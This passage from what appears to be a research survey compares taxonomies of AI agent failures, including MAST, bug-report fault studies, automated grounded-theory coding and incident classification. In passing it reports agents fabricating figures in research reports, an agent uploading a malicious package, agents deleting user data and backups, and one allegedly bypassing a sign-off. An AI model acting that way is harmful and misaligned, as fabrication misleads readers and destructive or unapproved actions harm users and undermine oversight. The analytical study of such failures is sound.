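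The age of the models therefore matters. The traces came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all now well behind the frontier. The contrast between CodeLlama and Qwen suggests that a better model can nearly eliminate some categories of failure. Later studies would need to test whether newer systems also fail in ways that require new categories.

### MAST on newer systems

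Several teams have applied MAST to newer models without changing it. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses it for systems that learn how to organize their agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses it to compare failed and successful investigations run on Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. With Gemini, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Step repetition was the most common mode for every model, but with Gemini it appeared in 59% of successful runs as well as 71% of failed ones. Some repetition may just be how an agent explores a problem, so the most common failure mode in these runs may often be harmless.

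A failure mode that was almost absent from the original traces can also be common in another system. "Ignored other agent's input" made up 0.2% of failures in April 2025. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where an agent can consult a stronger model, it was one of the two dominant errors, though it was much rarer on a benchmark of customer-service tasks than on one of software repairs. This counts in MAST's favour, because the annotators kept a category that barely occurred in their own data and it later fit another system's failures.

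Other studies found gaps in MAST. *MAADBench* (2026) had to add two families of failure, one for errors that spread from an earlier step and one for the limits of a single agent, such as falling for a distractor or getting a calculation wrong. A sample trace in the documentation for MAST's software shows the second gap. One agent says that 1 + 1 is 3, and the other declares the task complete without checking the answer. MAST has a failure mode for the missing check but doesn't have one for the arithmetic error.

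*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of its failure modes have no MAST counterpart because they can occur only with separate owners or private information. It also excludes three MAST failure modes, step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset, which it says presuppose a shared process. Those three made up 23% of MAST's failures in April 2025. Excluding step repetition seems too strict, since a single agent can repeat itself, but the other two look like products of frameworks where agents share one conversation.

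*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) makes the broadest comparison, using 65 types of failure drawn from research papers and from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. All 14 MAST modes match at least one of the 65 types, but 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no MAST counterpart. When the researchers inspected 50 failures one by one, they judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them, whereas matching by type had implied 33. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 (a kappa of about 0.32), so it is evidently hard to code whether a failure fits a taxonomy. Still, both methods put most of the GitHub failures outside MAST.

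Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object instead that MAST describes failures but doesn't let a developer predict, from how a system is organized, which of the 14 modes to expect. They tried to predict how five ways of organizing agents would affect forecasts on 100 betting markets. Three of the five predictions were right about the direction of the effect, but no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

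### Faults that programmers found and fixed

GitHub failures fit MAST so poorly because bug reports mostly concern the code around the model. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied 40 popular code repositories for building or running agents. They filtered closed bug reports and accepted fixes, partly with a language model, and drew a stratified random sample of 385 from the remaining 13,602. A fix helps in categorizing a failure because it shows what the developers changed to solve it. One report describes agents that wouldn't stop running, and its fix shows that the fault was in the termination logic. MAST's category "unaware of termination conditions" describes the same behavior but doesn't identify its source.

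Two of the researchers coded the sample in batches of 25, meeting after each batch to settle disagreements and revise their guidelines. They first assigned labels such as "token-limit overflows" (open coding), then grouped the labels by shared causes (axial coding), and finally arranged the groups under parts of an agent's architecture (selective coding). This produced 34 types of fault in 14 categories and four dimensions.

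| Dimension | Faults | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the language model (48) |
| Context and memory | 67 | Interpretation of inputs (59) |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | Access to shared resources such as files (21) |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Software dependencies and environment (72) |

Many of these failures are ordinary software problems. One agent framework wouldn't install on Windows because it relied on a library that doesn't support it, and another couldn't download projects with Cyrillic filenames. Only 24 reports had odd agent behavior as their symptom, the kind of failure MAST describes. The largest category would be familiar to programmers, and Shah and colleagues had no comparison group for their claim that agents fail in fundamentally different ways from traditional software, because they coded only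 agent failures.

The four dimensions also owe much to the researchers' prior ideas. They said they aimed to link faults to components, which they thought earlier taxonomies had neglected, and the dimensions correspond to agent capabilities described in earlier surveys. Strauss and Corbin's selective coding ties all categories to one core category, but here it produced four headings. A developer looking for a fault would probably still prefer these headings to a theory.

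Shah and colleagues write that they classified all 385 cases, but the faults in the four dimensions total 370, the symptoms 352 and the root causes 361. The paper doesn't explain the missing cases, which would be the most interesting ones in the sample if they fitted no category. It also doesn't report any agreement on the coding of faults. It gives kappas only for which repositories to include (0.32 at first, 0.83 after the annotators revised their criteria) and what type each one was (0.86).

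To validate their taxonomy, Shah and colleagues asked 145 developers to rate the relevance of each fault type from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 3.97, and 122 developers said the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience. Most taxonomies of AI failure lack such a check by outsiders. But the developers were judging a finished list, and they could have found every fault type relevant without thinking that the taxonomy divided the subject well.

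In response to the survey's open question, developers said that the taxonomy neglected output that looks correct but is logically wrong, breakdowns in coordination between agents (which MAST covers well), and agents that keep calling paid services after finishing the task. They also mentioned workflows that get stuck waiting for human approval. These developers had evidently seen such failures, but a sample of fixed bugs contains few of them, perhaps because developers can't fix a model's poor decisions by changing a line of code.

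### A taxonomy coded by people and models

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) studies how they fail, using about 1,000 reports on 100 tasks. Five language models did the open coding, and the team then merged similar labels and dropped rare ones, which left 51 concepts. Three human experts then coded samples over three rounds, discussing their differences for about five hours each time, and helped to reduce the concepts to 14 categories. These fall under reasoning, retrieval and generation.

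The OPPO team gave the models three "seed" concepts, based on earlier work including MAST, as examples of what a code looks like. One seed, "failure to understand requirements", became a final category with a definition that differs from the original by one word ("system" instead of "agent"). The other two, about skipping a necessary search and ignoring the required format, have close counterparts among the final 14. These three categories account for 38% of all failures. They may be common because agents often fail in these ways, or because the models were given the seeds before they started coding.

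To check saturation, the team coded 36 records from two agents it had kept out of the earlier stages, and found no new category. With a sample of that size, up to about 8% of such records could still need one. Pruning rare labels is a bigger problem, because it removed unusual failures before the team formed the categories. On the same two agents, human experts and a model agreed closely about the three headings, with Krippendorff's alpha at 0.82 and 0.85.

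The largest category is "strategic content fabrication", with 19% of failures. In one essay about investors, an agent gave a private fund's annual return as 30.2%. The figure is probably invented, since such data are generally not public. A trace can show that a figure has no source, but "strategic" implies an intention to deceive, which is harder to establish. Some tasks also encouraged invention by requiring interviews with users or industry experts, which these agents had no way to conduct. An agent should say that it can't do the interviews, but the 19% partly reflects what the team asked for.

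The models' coding could also rest on factual errors. Before coding, a model wrote an analysis of each failure. In the one the team printed as a representative example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an agent had invented "Obsidian Bases", a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, but Obsidian did release a core plugin called Bases in 2025. One example doesn't show how often such mistakes happened, but this kind of mistake would have inflated the largest category.

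### Traces, bug reports and the news

The three kinds of record miss different things, which explains much of the difference between the lists.

| | News reports | Execution traces | Bug reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show best | Who suffered, and what people could do about it | The order of messages and actions | The faulty component and its repair |
| Mostly lack | The mechanism | Anyone outside the task | Harm, and failures nobody could fix |
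| How a case gets in | Somebody notices harm and publishes it | Researchers run a test on a system whose logs they can read | Developers report a problem and solve it |
| A typical case | Rental firms open without their bookings | A Tic-Tac-Toe program declares the wrong winner | A framework fails to install |

Benchmark runs involve no outsiders, so their traces contain no harm to outsiders. Of the 12 modes that Wang and colleagues built from incident reports, "no effective repair" and "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency" have no counterpart in MAST, since nobody in a benchmark run has lost data or grown attached to a chatbot. MAST's step repetition and information withholding have no close counterpart in the incident-based list, because a user sees only that the task failed.

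A few modes match across the two kinds of record. "Task derailment" is close to "accumulated behavioral drift", and a missing check in MAST is often recorded as "failure goes undetected" once the result reaches a user. These matches are stronger evidence than matches between two lists built from news stories, because the analysts worked from different material.

Neither list fully covers the incident with Yue's inbox. MAST's "loss of conversation history" describes the disappearance of her instruction well, and more precisely than any of the 12 modes does. But the same label would apply to agents that lost track of a chess program, and MAST has no mode for a person who can't stop the agent from her phone. For PocketOS, a MAST coder might choose "fail to ask for clarification", based on the agent's own confession. That code would leave out the fact that the backups were on the same volume,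 which determined how bad the loss was.

Access also limits which systems researchers can study through traces. Cemri and colleagues tested Manus, a commercial agent, and found that it solved 60% of their programming tasks, but they had to leave it out of the main collection because they couldn't get complete traces. Most products in the news are also commercial systems whose complete traces researchers can't get, so the systems with the best-documented failures are often not the ones that harm people.

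The transcript of Claude Mythos 5 uploading a malicious package is one of the few public records that combine a detailed trace with real intrusions into outside systems. None of MAST's modes fits it well. The model acted on its belief that the internet was simulated, so the failure was not a mismatch between its reasoning and its actions. "Disobey task specification" might cover the result, but not the biased reasoning behind that belief.

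## Grounded theory carried out by language models

Cemri and colleagues' annotators took days to code 150 traces by hand, and a single benchmark can produce thousands. Several research teams have therefore used language models to do the coding. This saves time and lets researchers repeat a whole analysis with a different coder, different traces or different instructions. Few could do that with human analysts, and it comes close to the experiment that has been missing from the dispute over whether categories emerge from the data.

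### The first automated systems

*AcademiaOS* (Übellacker, 2024) describes software that develops a grounded theory with language models under a researcher's supervision. The model codes interviews or other documents piece by piece, using their own words. It then groups the codes into more abstract themes, and the themes into broader dimensions. Before writing the theory, the model suggests existing theories that might apply, and the software includes these in the prompt for the final theory, which is meant to be novel. Glaser would have called this forcing, but a reader can see where it happens. A study of 19 users suggests that researchers would accept such a tool, but it doesn't test whether the theories are good.

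Two systems from September 2025 need less supervision. One of them, *HICode* (Zhong, Wang and Field, 2025), uses a model to label the data and then cluster the labels into increasingly broad themes. Zhong, Wang and Field compared these themes with ones people had identified in three datasets. They also tried the system on court documents about the US opioid crisis, where it identified the drug companies' aggressive marketing.

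*LOGOS* (Pi, Yang and Nguyen, 2025) adds relations between the codes. A model writes 20 codes for each stretch of text, and software groups codes with similar meanings. A smaller model then decides whether similar pairs within each group are equivalent, separate, or a broader code and a narrower one. LOGOS merges equivalent codes and drops those that appear fewer than six times, unless a broader code can absorb them. This keeps the codebook tidy, but it could remove the code for a rare, severe failure.

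Pi and colleagues tested LOGOS on the traces behind MAST, Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. LOGOS produced 286 codes, which a model grouped into 30 clusters. A model then looked for matches to 17 expert codes among the clusters and found them for 80.4% of the codes on average, and 88.2% (15 of 17) with the best setup. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because MAST has only 14 failure modes, so the 17 codes presumably include its three headings, which are broad and easy to match. An expert code also counted as found if any of the 30 clusters matched it, and clusters that matched nothing did not lower the score.

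The measurements on unseen documents are more informative. When a model simply coded each document, only 21% of its codes were of any use on new documents, but the codes described those documents fairly well (0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, as scored by a model). When a method kept only the names of clusters, 92% of the codes were of use, but the description score fell to 0.48. LOGOS was in between, at 89% and 0.54, and further rounds of refinement made its codes more reusable but less descriptive. An analyst faces the same trade-off when choosing between "does not detect glass" and the broader "does not detect an obstacle".

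### How AutoTraceGT codes traces

In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that LOGOS replaces axial and selective coding with clustering, and that such systems stop after a fixed number of rounds without checking for saturation. Their system, AutoTraceGT, divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

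The *open-coding agent* reads one trace at a time, in chunks of 50 messages, and carries a memo from one chunk to the next. For each episode, it records a code of two to five words, the steps the code covers, and a word-for-word quotation. It is instructed to code the kind of behavior, not the action. For example, if a system requests the same directory three times, the code should be "re-examines same ground without advancing" rather than "requests directory listing repeatedly". The agent is also told not to use technical terms such as "hallucination" and "context window", and to rewrite any code it could have written before reading the trace.

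This is a serious attempt to prevent forcing, but it mainly controls vocabulary. A model that learned the concept of hallucination in training can still apply it under another name. The instructions also call for codes that could apply to many kinds of system, so the codes will sound general whether or not the behavior they describe is general.

The *axial-coding agent* takes the codes from a batch of 30 traces, groups them into categories with definitions, and proposes relations between the categories. It sets aside codes that fit no category. Its input also identifies which traces ended in failure, and it records whether each category occurs in failures, successes or both.

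The *codebook manager* then compares the batch's categories with those from earlier batches. It can add a new category, merge it into an existing one, split a category, or flag a problem, and it logs a reason each time. This is constant comparison, and the log is a better record than most human teams keep. In one run on programming traces, the first batch produced a category called "edit application errors", with nine supporting codes. Over the next nine versions of the codebook, the manager merged ten more proposals into it, including "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits", which brought it to 84 supporting codes. An engineer might have kept edits to the wrong file separate from edits that break the syntax, and the log shows where the manager merged them.

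When coding stops, the *theoretical-coding agent* reads only the codebook and the log. It picks a core category and arranges the others around it as conditions, contexts, strategies and consequences. This arrangement is close to Strauss and Corbin's scheme, so the last pass reintroduces a predefined framework.

AutoTraceGT also leaves out theoretical sampling in its main results, which use randomly drawn traces. Lu and colleagues tried choosing traces based on the current codebook, which produced fewer weakly supported categories but took longer to finish, so they kept the random draw. Random sampling is reasonable for measuring saturation, but it removes one of grounded theory's main safeguards against forcing.

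### When the coding stops

Coding stops after two consecutive rounds in which less than 20% of the manager's actions add a new category. Lu and colleagues first state the rule as a number of additions, but the threshold they used, 0.2, applies to the share of actions. The system can therefore stop while the manager is still adding categories, for example if it adds one in each of two rounds of ten actions.

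Most runs ended with fewer additions than that. In 12 runs on the programming traces, the median share in the last round was 5.6% and the highest was 16.7%. With a stricter threshold of 0.1, GPT-4.1-mini would have needed another seven batches on average, or about 210 traces.

The chance that the next trace shows something new may be high even when the share is very low. The manager receives only the categories that the axial-coding agent has formed from 30 traces. Codes that fit no category have already dropped out, so an odd failure that occurs once may never count as an addition.

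The manager is also instructed to merge a new category whenever it finds a compatible one, a policy called "merge-first." This lowers the count of new categories, so a falling count could reflect the policy instead of the data. To check, Lu and colleagues repeated the later stages of one analysis with a prompt that favored neither adding nor merging. The average share of additions rose only from 12.5% to 12.9%, and the run still met the stopping rule, but the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20. Judging by this one run, the merge-first policy doesn't explain why the coding stopped, but it does affect how many kinds of failure a reader would think there are.

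Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not the same as theoretical saturation. They suggest that a future version could also depend on how many examples each category has and whether the relations between categories are stable. These additions would bring the rule closer to meaning saturation.

The process is cheap enough to repeat. A complete codebook made with GPT-5-mini cost $0.74 to $1.91, while Lu and colleagues estimate that a person would cost about $3.33 per trace. An analyst could therefore try competing frameworks on the same data, as Kelle advises, although AutoTraceGT doesn't do this automatically.

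### An experiment on emergence

Lu and colleagues report using more than 7,500 traces from six datasets, although the counts in their dataset table add up to 6,180. The main experiment used four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B) and three datasets of about 2,000 traces each, from customer service, web browsing and programming. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they made three codebooks from separate sets of traces.

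To compare the codebooks, they used software to represent the overall meaning of each one as a list of numbers. Codebooks from the same combination had a median similarity of 0.929, compared with 0.791 for codebooks from different combinations. All 12 combinations were more consistent than 95% of the pairs from different combinations.

This shows that the system is stable, but the measure is crude. Even codebooks with different subjects or coders score about 0.79, and comparing overall meaning doesn't show whether two codebooks contain the same categories. The 20-category and 26-category codebooks from the merging test had a similarity of 0.957, higher than that of most repeat runs.

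The comparison between models comes closer to testing emergence. Lu and colleagues measured how far the categories in one codebook covered those in another. For all three datasets, codebooks by different models on the same traces matched better than codebooks by the same model on different traces. If the models had simply imposed their own categories, two codebooks by the same model should have matched well even when the traces came from different tasks. Shuffling the dataset labels 1,000 times also gave lower matches (p < 0.001 for each dataset).

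So the categories depend on the traces, and the evidence for this is stronger than Armstrong et al. could get from their small study. The three datasets also differ in subject, so it is harder to tell how much the categories depend on how the agents failed. Two models that read customer-service traces will both write categories about payments (one of the codebook features is "Finds payment error late; escalates"), and this alone would make their categories match more closely. A harder test would use traces about the same subject in which the agents fail for different reasons.

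The experiment also can't rule out that the models agree because they share concepts. All four come from OpenAI and probably learned from much of the same text, so they may agree for the same reason that similarly trained human analysts do. If every model applied a concept to every dataset, the match would rise both on the same traces and on different traces, so comparing the two wouldn't detect it.

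The core categories may contain such a concept. On three further datasets, AutoTraceGT's core categories were "feedback-decoupled control" for household tasks, "persistent repetition without adaptation" for general-assistant tasks, and "ritualized non-diagnostic search" for online shopping. All three describe an agent that continues without using the results of its actions. Lu and colleagues take this as agreement with an earlier expert account, in which early errors spread to later steps. Agents may fail this way on all three tasks, but GPT-5-mini may also tend to describe failure this way.

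In a small check on the programming traces only, Google's Gemini-3-Flash also reached the stopping point. Its codebooks had a median of 11 categories, compared with 20 in the GPT-5-mini codebook used for the merging test. Lu and colleagues don't report how well the two models' categories match, and they say that one model on one dataset can't establish agreement across model families. Until someone repeats the full comparison with models from several companies, the result supports a limited form of emergence, in which the data shape the categories but the coder's background may too.

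### Comparison with human taxonomies

Human experts had already built failure taxonomies for the household (ALFWorld), assistant (GAIA) and shopping (WebShop) datasets. Lu and colleagues used AutoTraceGT with GPT-5-mini to code the same traces, and GPT-5 judged which categories matched the human ones. In the table, recall is the share of human failure modes that the codebook covers, and precision is the share of the codebook's categories that have a human counterpart. The next column gives the share of traces for which at least one category covers the human-written explanation. The last column is for a codebook that the same model made in a single pass.

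| Dataset | Human categories | AutoTraceGT categories | Recall | Precision | Traces explained | Recall in a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% | 60.0% |
| GAIA | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| WebShop | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% | 63.6% |

Repeated coding found more of the human-identified failure modes than a single pass did. Part of the gain comes from its longer codebooks, since each extra category is another chance of a match and the single-pass codebooks had only 10 to 12 categories. On ALFWorld, the single pass had higher precision (70.0%).

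The figures are approximate. The percentages can't be simple shares of the categories listed, since 75.0% of 15 human categories would be 11.25. The number of traces used in the test is also unclear. The main text mentions about 500 per dataset, but the table of datasets lists 100 for ALFWorld and 50 each for the other two. With 50 traces and batches of 30, the coding would have run out of data after two rounds. The first round starts from an empty codebook, so the stopping rule could hardly have been met.

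A language model from the same family as the coder judged the matches, which could have inflated the scores. Lu and colleagues asked two graduate students to judge 100 pairs of categories without seeing the model's decisions. The students agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, and with the model at 0.66 and 0.76. On the 87 pairs where the students agreed, they disagreed with seven of the model's non-matches and one of its matches, so the model was, if anything, too strict about categories. The students didn't check its decisions about individual traces.

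Seventeen of AutoTraceGT's categories had no human counterpart. The students examined the traces behind them and judged all 17 to be real behaviors, though they agreed on only 14 as related to failure. Lu and colleagues give one example from each dataset:

| Category | What happens | Why the human list missed it |
|---|---|---|
| noncompliant inaction | The agent takes no permitted action when one is required | "Invalid action" and "impossible action" both assume that it tried something |
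| signaled-but-unrealized shifts | The agent announces a new plan but doesn't carry it out | The failure lies between planning and action, which the list separates |
| mode oscillation without synthesis | The agent switches between turning pages and starting over, without using what it finds | The list has only a general label for inefficient plans |

The second category is the most interesting because it crosses a boundary built into the human taxonomy. But it is nearly the same as MAST's "reasoning–action mismatch", which human annotators found in other traces. The third category mostly subdivides an existing label, which is worth doing if the different kinds of inefficiency need different fixes.

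### Explaining and predicting failure

AutoTraceGT also produces hypotheses. One, from the programming traces, is that successful agents reproduce a bug before making a targeted edit, while unsuccessful ones make broad changes based on unchecked assumptions. Another, from the web-browsing traces, is that declaring the task finished without checking the result leads to failure, while clicking a visible button doesn't in itself.

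Lu and colleagues then had a model mark which categories occurred in each trace, and estimated how the categories were related to the outcome. The signs of these relationships matched the hypotheses, but the traces came from the same datasets, so this was not an independent test. The fit also varied widely on the customer-service traces, where a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of how well the categories account for the outcome) was 0.62 with 170 traces and 0.11 with 792.

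The prediction experiment was stricter. Lu and colleagues built the codebook from one set of traces, then tested whether a classifier using it could predict failure in other traces from the first half of each. They compared this method with asking a model directly for a prediction, and with using a codebook that a model wrote after seeing a few example traces. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

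AutoTraceGT's codebook beat direct prediction in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but it beat the quickly written codebook in only seven. On customer service it lost to that codebook with all four models, and with GPT-5-mini it also lost to a method that grouped traces with similar text. Using both codebooks together worked best, beating both baselines in 10 of the 12 combinations. The highest score was about 0.50, for web browsing. AutoTraceGT's categories therefore contain some information about what goes wrong, but the quickly written codebook often contains as much, and the two evidently capture different information.

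### Broad labels and fine labels

Other researchers let models build only part of a taxonomy. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates among agents that discussed a question before answering it. They fixed six broad dimensions in advance, such as reasoning, consensus and recovery from errors. Models then proposed narrower labels from the traces and clustered whatever didn't fit to see whether it needed a new label.

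Pitre and colleagues checked the taxonomy on 200 debates, with three human annotators for each. The annotators first described in their own words what had gone wrong, without seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fit a broad category and 93.4% fit a fine-grained label. This tests coverage better than asking people to choose from a finished list, although the researchers matched the descriptions to the taxonomy themselves.

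The annotators then applied the taxonomy, and so did the models.

| | Broad labels | Fine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (Jaccard) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Models against the settled human labels (F1) | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Models and people both assign broad labels better than fine ones. The two rows use different scales, Jaccard and F1. Jaccard divides the number of labels two coders share by the number that either of them used, and F1 gives a higher score for the same partial overlap. Converted to Jaccard, the models' scores are about 0.83 and 0.72, so the models agreed with the settled labels about as well as people agreed with each other.

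Broad labels are also easier to get right by chance. Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, so a coder who applied that label every time without reading anything would nearly always be right. Neither scale corrects for chance agreement, as kappa would. Pitre and colleagues ran the model's annotation twice for a narrower label, premature consensus, with almost the same definition each time. The two runs agreed on 81.2% of debates, but kappa was only 0.62.

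The instructions also affected the results here. The prompt for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for 500 successful ones didn't mention the outcome. The model still found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates. It found communication errors more often in successes than in failures, which Pitre and colleagues attribute mostly to the different prompts, so they interpret only the large differences between the two groups.

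Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, combined the two levels in the opposite order. They clustered 700 model-written descriptions of failures between pairs of agents into 16 themes, using a neutral prompt and a rule against biased names. They then arranged the themes in four stages, based on an existing theory of how people reach shared understanding in conversation. Adding an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompts recovered a substantial part of the performance they had lost by working in pairs. The stages were evidently useful even though they were borrowed, so a scheme's usefulness doesn't show that it emerged from the data.

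### Sorting incidents into MIT's categories

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses models for purely deductive coding. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a Claude model summarizes the reports on each incident in the AI Incident Database and assigns the incident a domain and subdomain from MIT's fixed list of risks. A second request to the model rates the severity of each type of harm. This request contains only structured information about the harm, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications.

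The tracker can apply a new list to old incidents, which would be too much work for a human team, and it stores a short reason for every label. Mylius called it a proof of concept. His spot checks suggested that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, with more disagreement about qualitative harms than countable ones.

More recent models do better on type of risk. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Claude Opus 5.5 labeled incidents with MIT's subdomains and other categories, and reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 of the incidents. It agreed with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 0.88 to 0.90 on type of risk, but only at 0.66 to 0.84 on which organization had deployed the system. That should be a factual question, so the lower agreement probably reflects how unclear the reports are.

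These figures are high for incident reports, so it is reasonable to count incidents by MIT's types of risk. But they don't measure whether MIT's list suits the incidents. AutoTraceGT might add a category when a trace doesn't fit, but a model with a fixed list can only assign the nearest label or leave the incident unclassified. The Antigravity deletion's uninformative label, "Lack of capability or robustness", comes from MIT's list.

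### Models and real incident reports

Nearly all the inductive systems have coded traces, interviews or other documents rather than incident reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* comes closest to applying automated grounded theory to the public collections of incident reports, but its categories describe how people responded to failures rather than the failures themselves.

The model, GPT-5-mini, read one news article for each of 9,705 database entries and listed what companies, courts and others had done after the incident. Taking 2,000 incidents at a time, it then drafted taxonomies of these actions "based solely on the data". The researchers compared the drafts by hand with MIT's existing taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk. They kept MIT's categories where a draft matched them, and grouped most of the remainder into four new ones, including legal action, and avoidance and denial. The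 new subcategories account for 37% to 42% of all labels, depending on the collection, so MIT's taxonomy had left out a good deal. But the researchers tried to fit every draft category into that taxonomy first, and a person made each final decision.

A second model checked 375 of the extracted statements against their source articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution. Such omissions may do little harm in a list of responses, but they would be serious in a study of causes. For example, a report that Kiro allegedly bypassed a sign-off would become a statement that it did, and the uncertainty would be lost before coding began.

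Other large projects use models to sort incidents, not to find new categories. *RiskNet* (2026), for example, draws on millions of news records in several languages, groups reports of the same event, and labels each incident by type of risk. Zhan and colleagues automated only part of their analysis. No published study seems to have used models for the whole process of coding incident reports into failure categories.

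In such a study, the model may have read extensive commentary on well-known incidents during training, along with the taxonomies that already classify them. This problem hardly arises with private traces. A model that coded the Replit deletion as a "boundary violation" might be recalling Wang and colleagues' label. Researchers could reduce the risk by using only incidents reported after the model's training data ends, and by checking whether the categories change when they remove company and product names.

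## Whether categories built on some systems fit others

A codebook for coding agents is more useful if it also describes shopping agents or next year's coding agents. Glaser and Strauss likewise wanted their study of dying patients to be useful outside the wards they had visited, and they thought a category could apply elsewhere only if the analyst did further work on it.

### From substantive to formal theory

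A substantive theory covers one area, such as care of the dying, while a formal theory covers an abstract topic found in many areas, such as stigma. Glaser (1965) explains in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* how to develop the first into the second. His example starts with nurses who gave more attention to patients whose deaths seemed a greater "social loss". Dropping some of the particulars gives a theory of how all hospital staff care for all patients. Dropping more gives a formal theory of how professionals' social values affect who gets their services, which might cover a lawyer choosing which waiting client to see first.

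Rewording alone doesn't achieve this. Glaser requires further analysis using material from other studies of the same abstract topic, however different their settings, so the analyst would have to find out what lawyers do. By that standard, replacing "coding agent" with "AI system" in "coding agent deletes data it should have kept" doesn't make it a category about AI in general. The analyst also has to look at robots, chatbots and benefits software, and may have to drop part of the category. The analyst dropped half the definition of *no working stop* after trying it on a loudspeaker.

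The founders gave little advice on how to do this well. In *Generating Formal Theory*, Glaser admits to being "far more humble" about formal theory. He writes that once analysts leave a particular area, it isn't clear how they should choose a core category or where to sample next, and the theory can seem to go in any direction they choose. He didn't publish a full guide until 2007. In *Book Review*, an admiring review of that guide, Nathaniel notes that few formal grounded theories existed even then.

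The guide's main advice is to keep one core category and sample widely for it, in new fieldwork, published studies and other people's descriptions. New categories extend the core category without changing the theory's meaning. An analyst of AI failures who follows this advice risks treating a system that doesn't fit the core category as one more variation of it.

Grounded theorists disagree about whether to pursue formal theory. *(Re)Grounding Grounded Theory* (Apramian, Cristancho and colleagues, 2017) compares four schools. Glaser wanted concepts that hold regardless of person, place and time. Strauss worried about how to balance abstraction against distortion. Adele Clarke, a later grounded theorist, gave up pursuing formal theory and relied on comparing cases. In *Conceptualization* (2002), Glaser complains that Strauss and Corbin lose generality by building specific conditions into their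 theories.

Conditions matter more for AI failures than Glaser's complaint suggests. The category "agent deletes data" fits many products, but PocketOS's customers lost three months of bookings because the backups were on the same volume as the data. Glaser also points out that people could still apply the theory of dying patients 33 years later, but hospitals and dying patients change slowly. Few AI products from three years ago work the way current ones do.

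### Three meanings of "generalize"

People who say that a set of failure categories generalizes may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The education researcher William Firestone distinguished these claims in 1993.

*Statistical generalization* means inferring how common something is in a population from how common it is in a sample. In Wang and colleagues' corpus, 22% of the high-autonomy incidents involved no timely intervention. A researcher would need something close to a random sample of all such failures to conclude that the figure is about 22% for them too, and the public collections are far from random.

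*Analytic generalization* means that a mechanism carries over from one case to another. An agent that completes many steps alone gives people fewer chances to step in, and this should hold for a shopping agent as well as a coding agent, even if the percentages differ. Finding the mechanism in a new case where it could have been absent is evidence for such a claim. Glaser describes this kind of generalization when he writes that a grounded theory generalizes from the unit studied to a process, not to a larger or similar unit. His example is "credentializing", which a four-year medical school and a six-week course for building contractors have in common. Both give out credentials partly to ensure good work, though the failure rate at one wouldn't be a sound estimate of the rate at the other.

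*Transferability* means that readers can judge whether a finding fits their own case. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, who made the term popular in the 1980s, gave readers most of the responsibility for this judgment because a researcher can't know every place where someone might use the result. The researcher has to describe the original setting in enough detail for readers to compare it with their own. A company with its own booking software could read Crane's account and check what its own tokens permit and where its backups are, which it couldn't do with a table of categories and percentages.

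Cemri and colleagues showed that coders could apply MAST's labels consistently to two unseen frameworks, and Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their modes at both levels of autonomy. Both results are evidence that the labels can be used in a new setting, but neither shows that the failures there have the same causes or happen as often.

### What abstraction costs

In a chapter of *Awareness of Dying* on applying theory, Glaser and Strauss (1965) discussed a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient that he is dying. Formal theory might lead the doctor to tell him, because the patient has to learn "to take the role of a terminal patient". Glaser and Strauss considered this too abstract to help anyone cope with the reactions of the patient, the family and the nurses. They preferred their own concept of an awareness context, meaning who knows that the patient is dying and who is pretending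 not to. This concept applies to many wards but still gives the doctor something specific to observe and change.

A category of AI failure can be made more abstract in the same way. The table starts with Crane's token at PocketOS, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Category | What it covers | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|
| Token for managing domains can delete storage volumes | One hosting company's customers | Offer a token that can only manage domains |
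| Credential allows more than its purpose | Any agent with a login, including the one that bought Fowler's eggs | Check what each credential permits before handing it over |
| Something granted for one purpose serves another | Personal data as well as credentials | Record what each grant was for |
| System does something people didn't want | Nearly every incident | Nothing in particular |

The second row is probably the most useful to most developers. The first helps only people who deal with that hosting company, and the last is true of almost everything, so it helps nobody. A regulator writing a single rule for data and credentials might reasonably prefer the third.

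An analyst who wants a taxonomy to fit more systems will be tempted to use the broader categories lower in the table, because a broad category rarely fails to fit. If a paper reports that its categories fit every system the researchers tried, the categories may be too broad for a developer to learn much from them.

### A failure list and 499 generative-AI incidents

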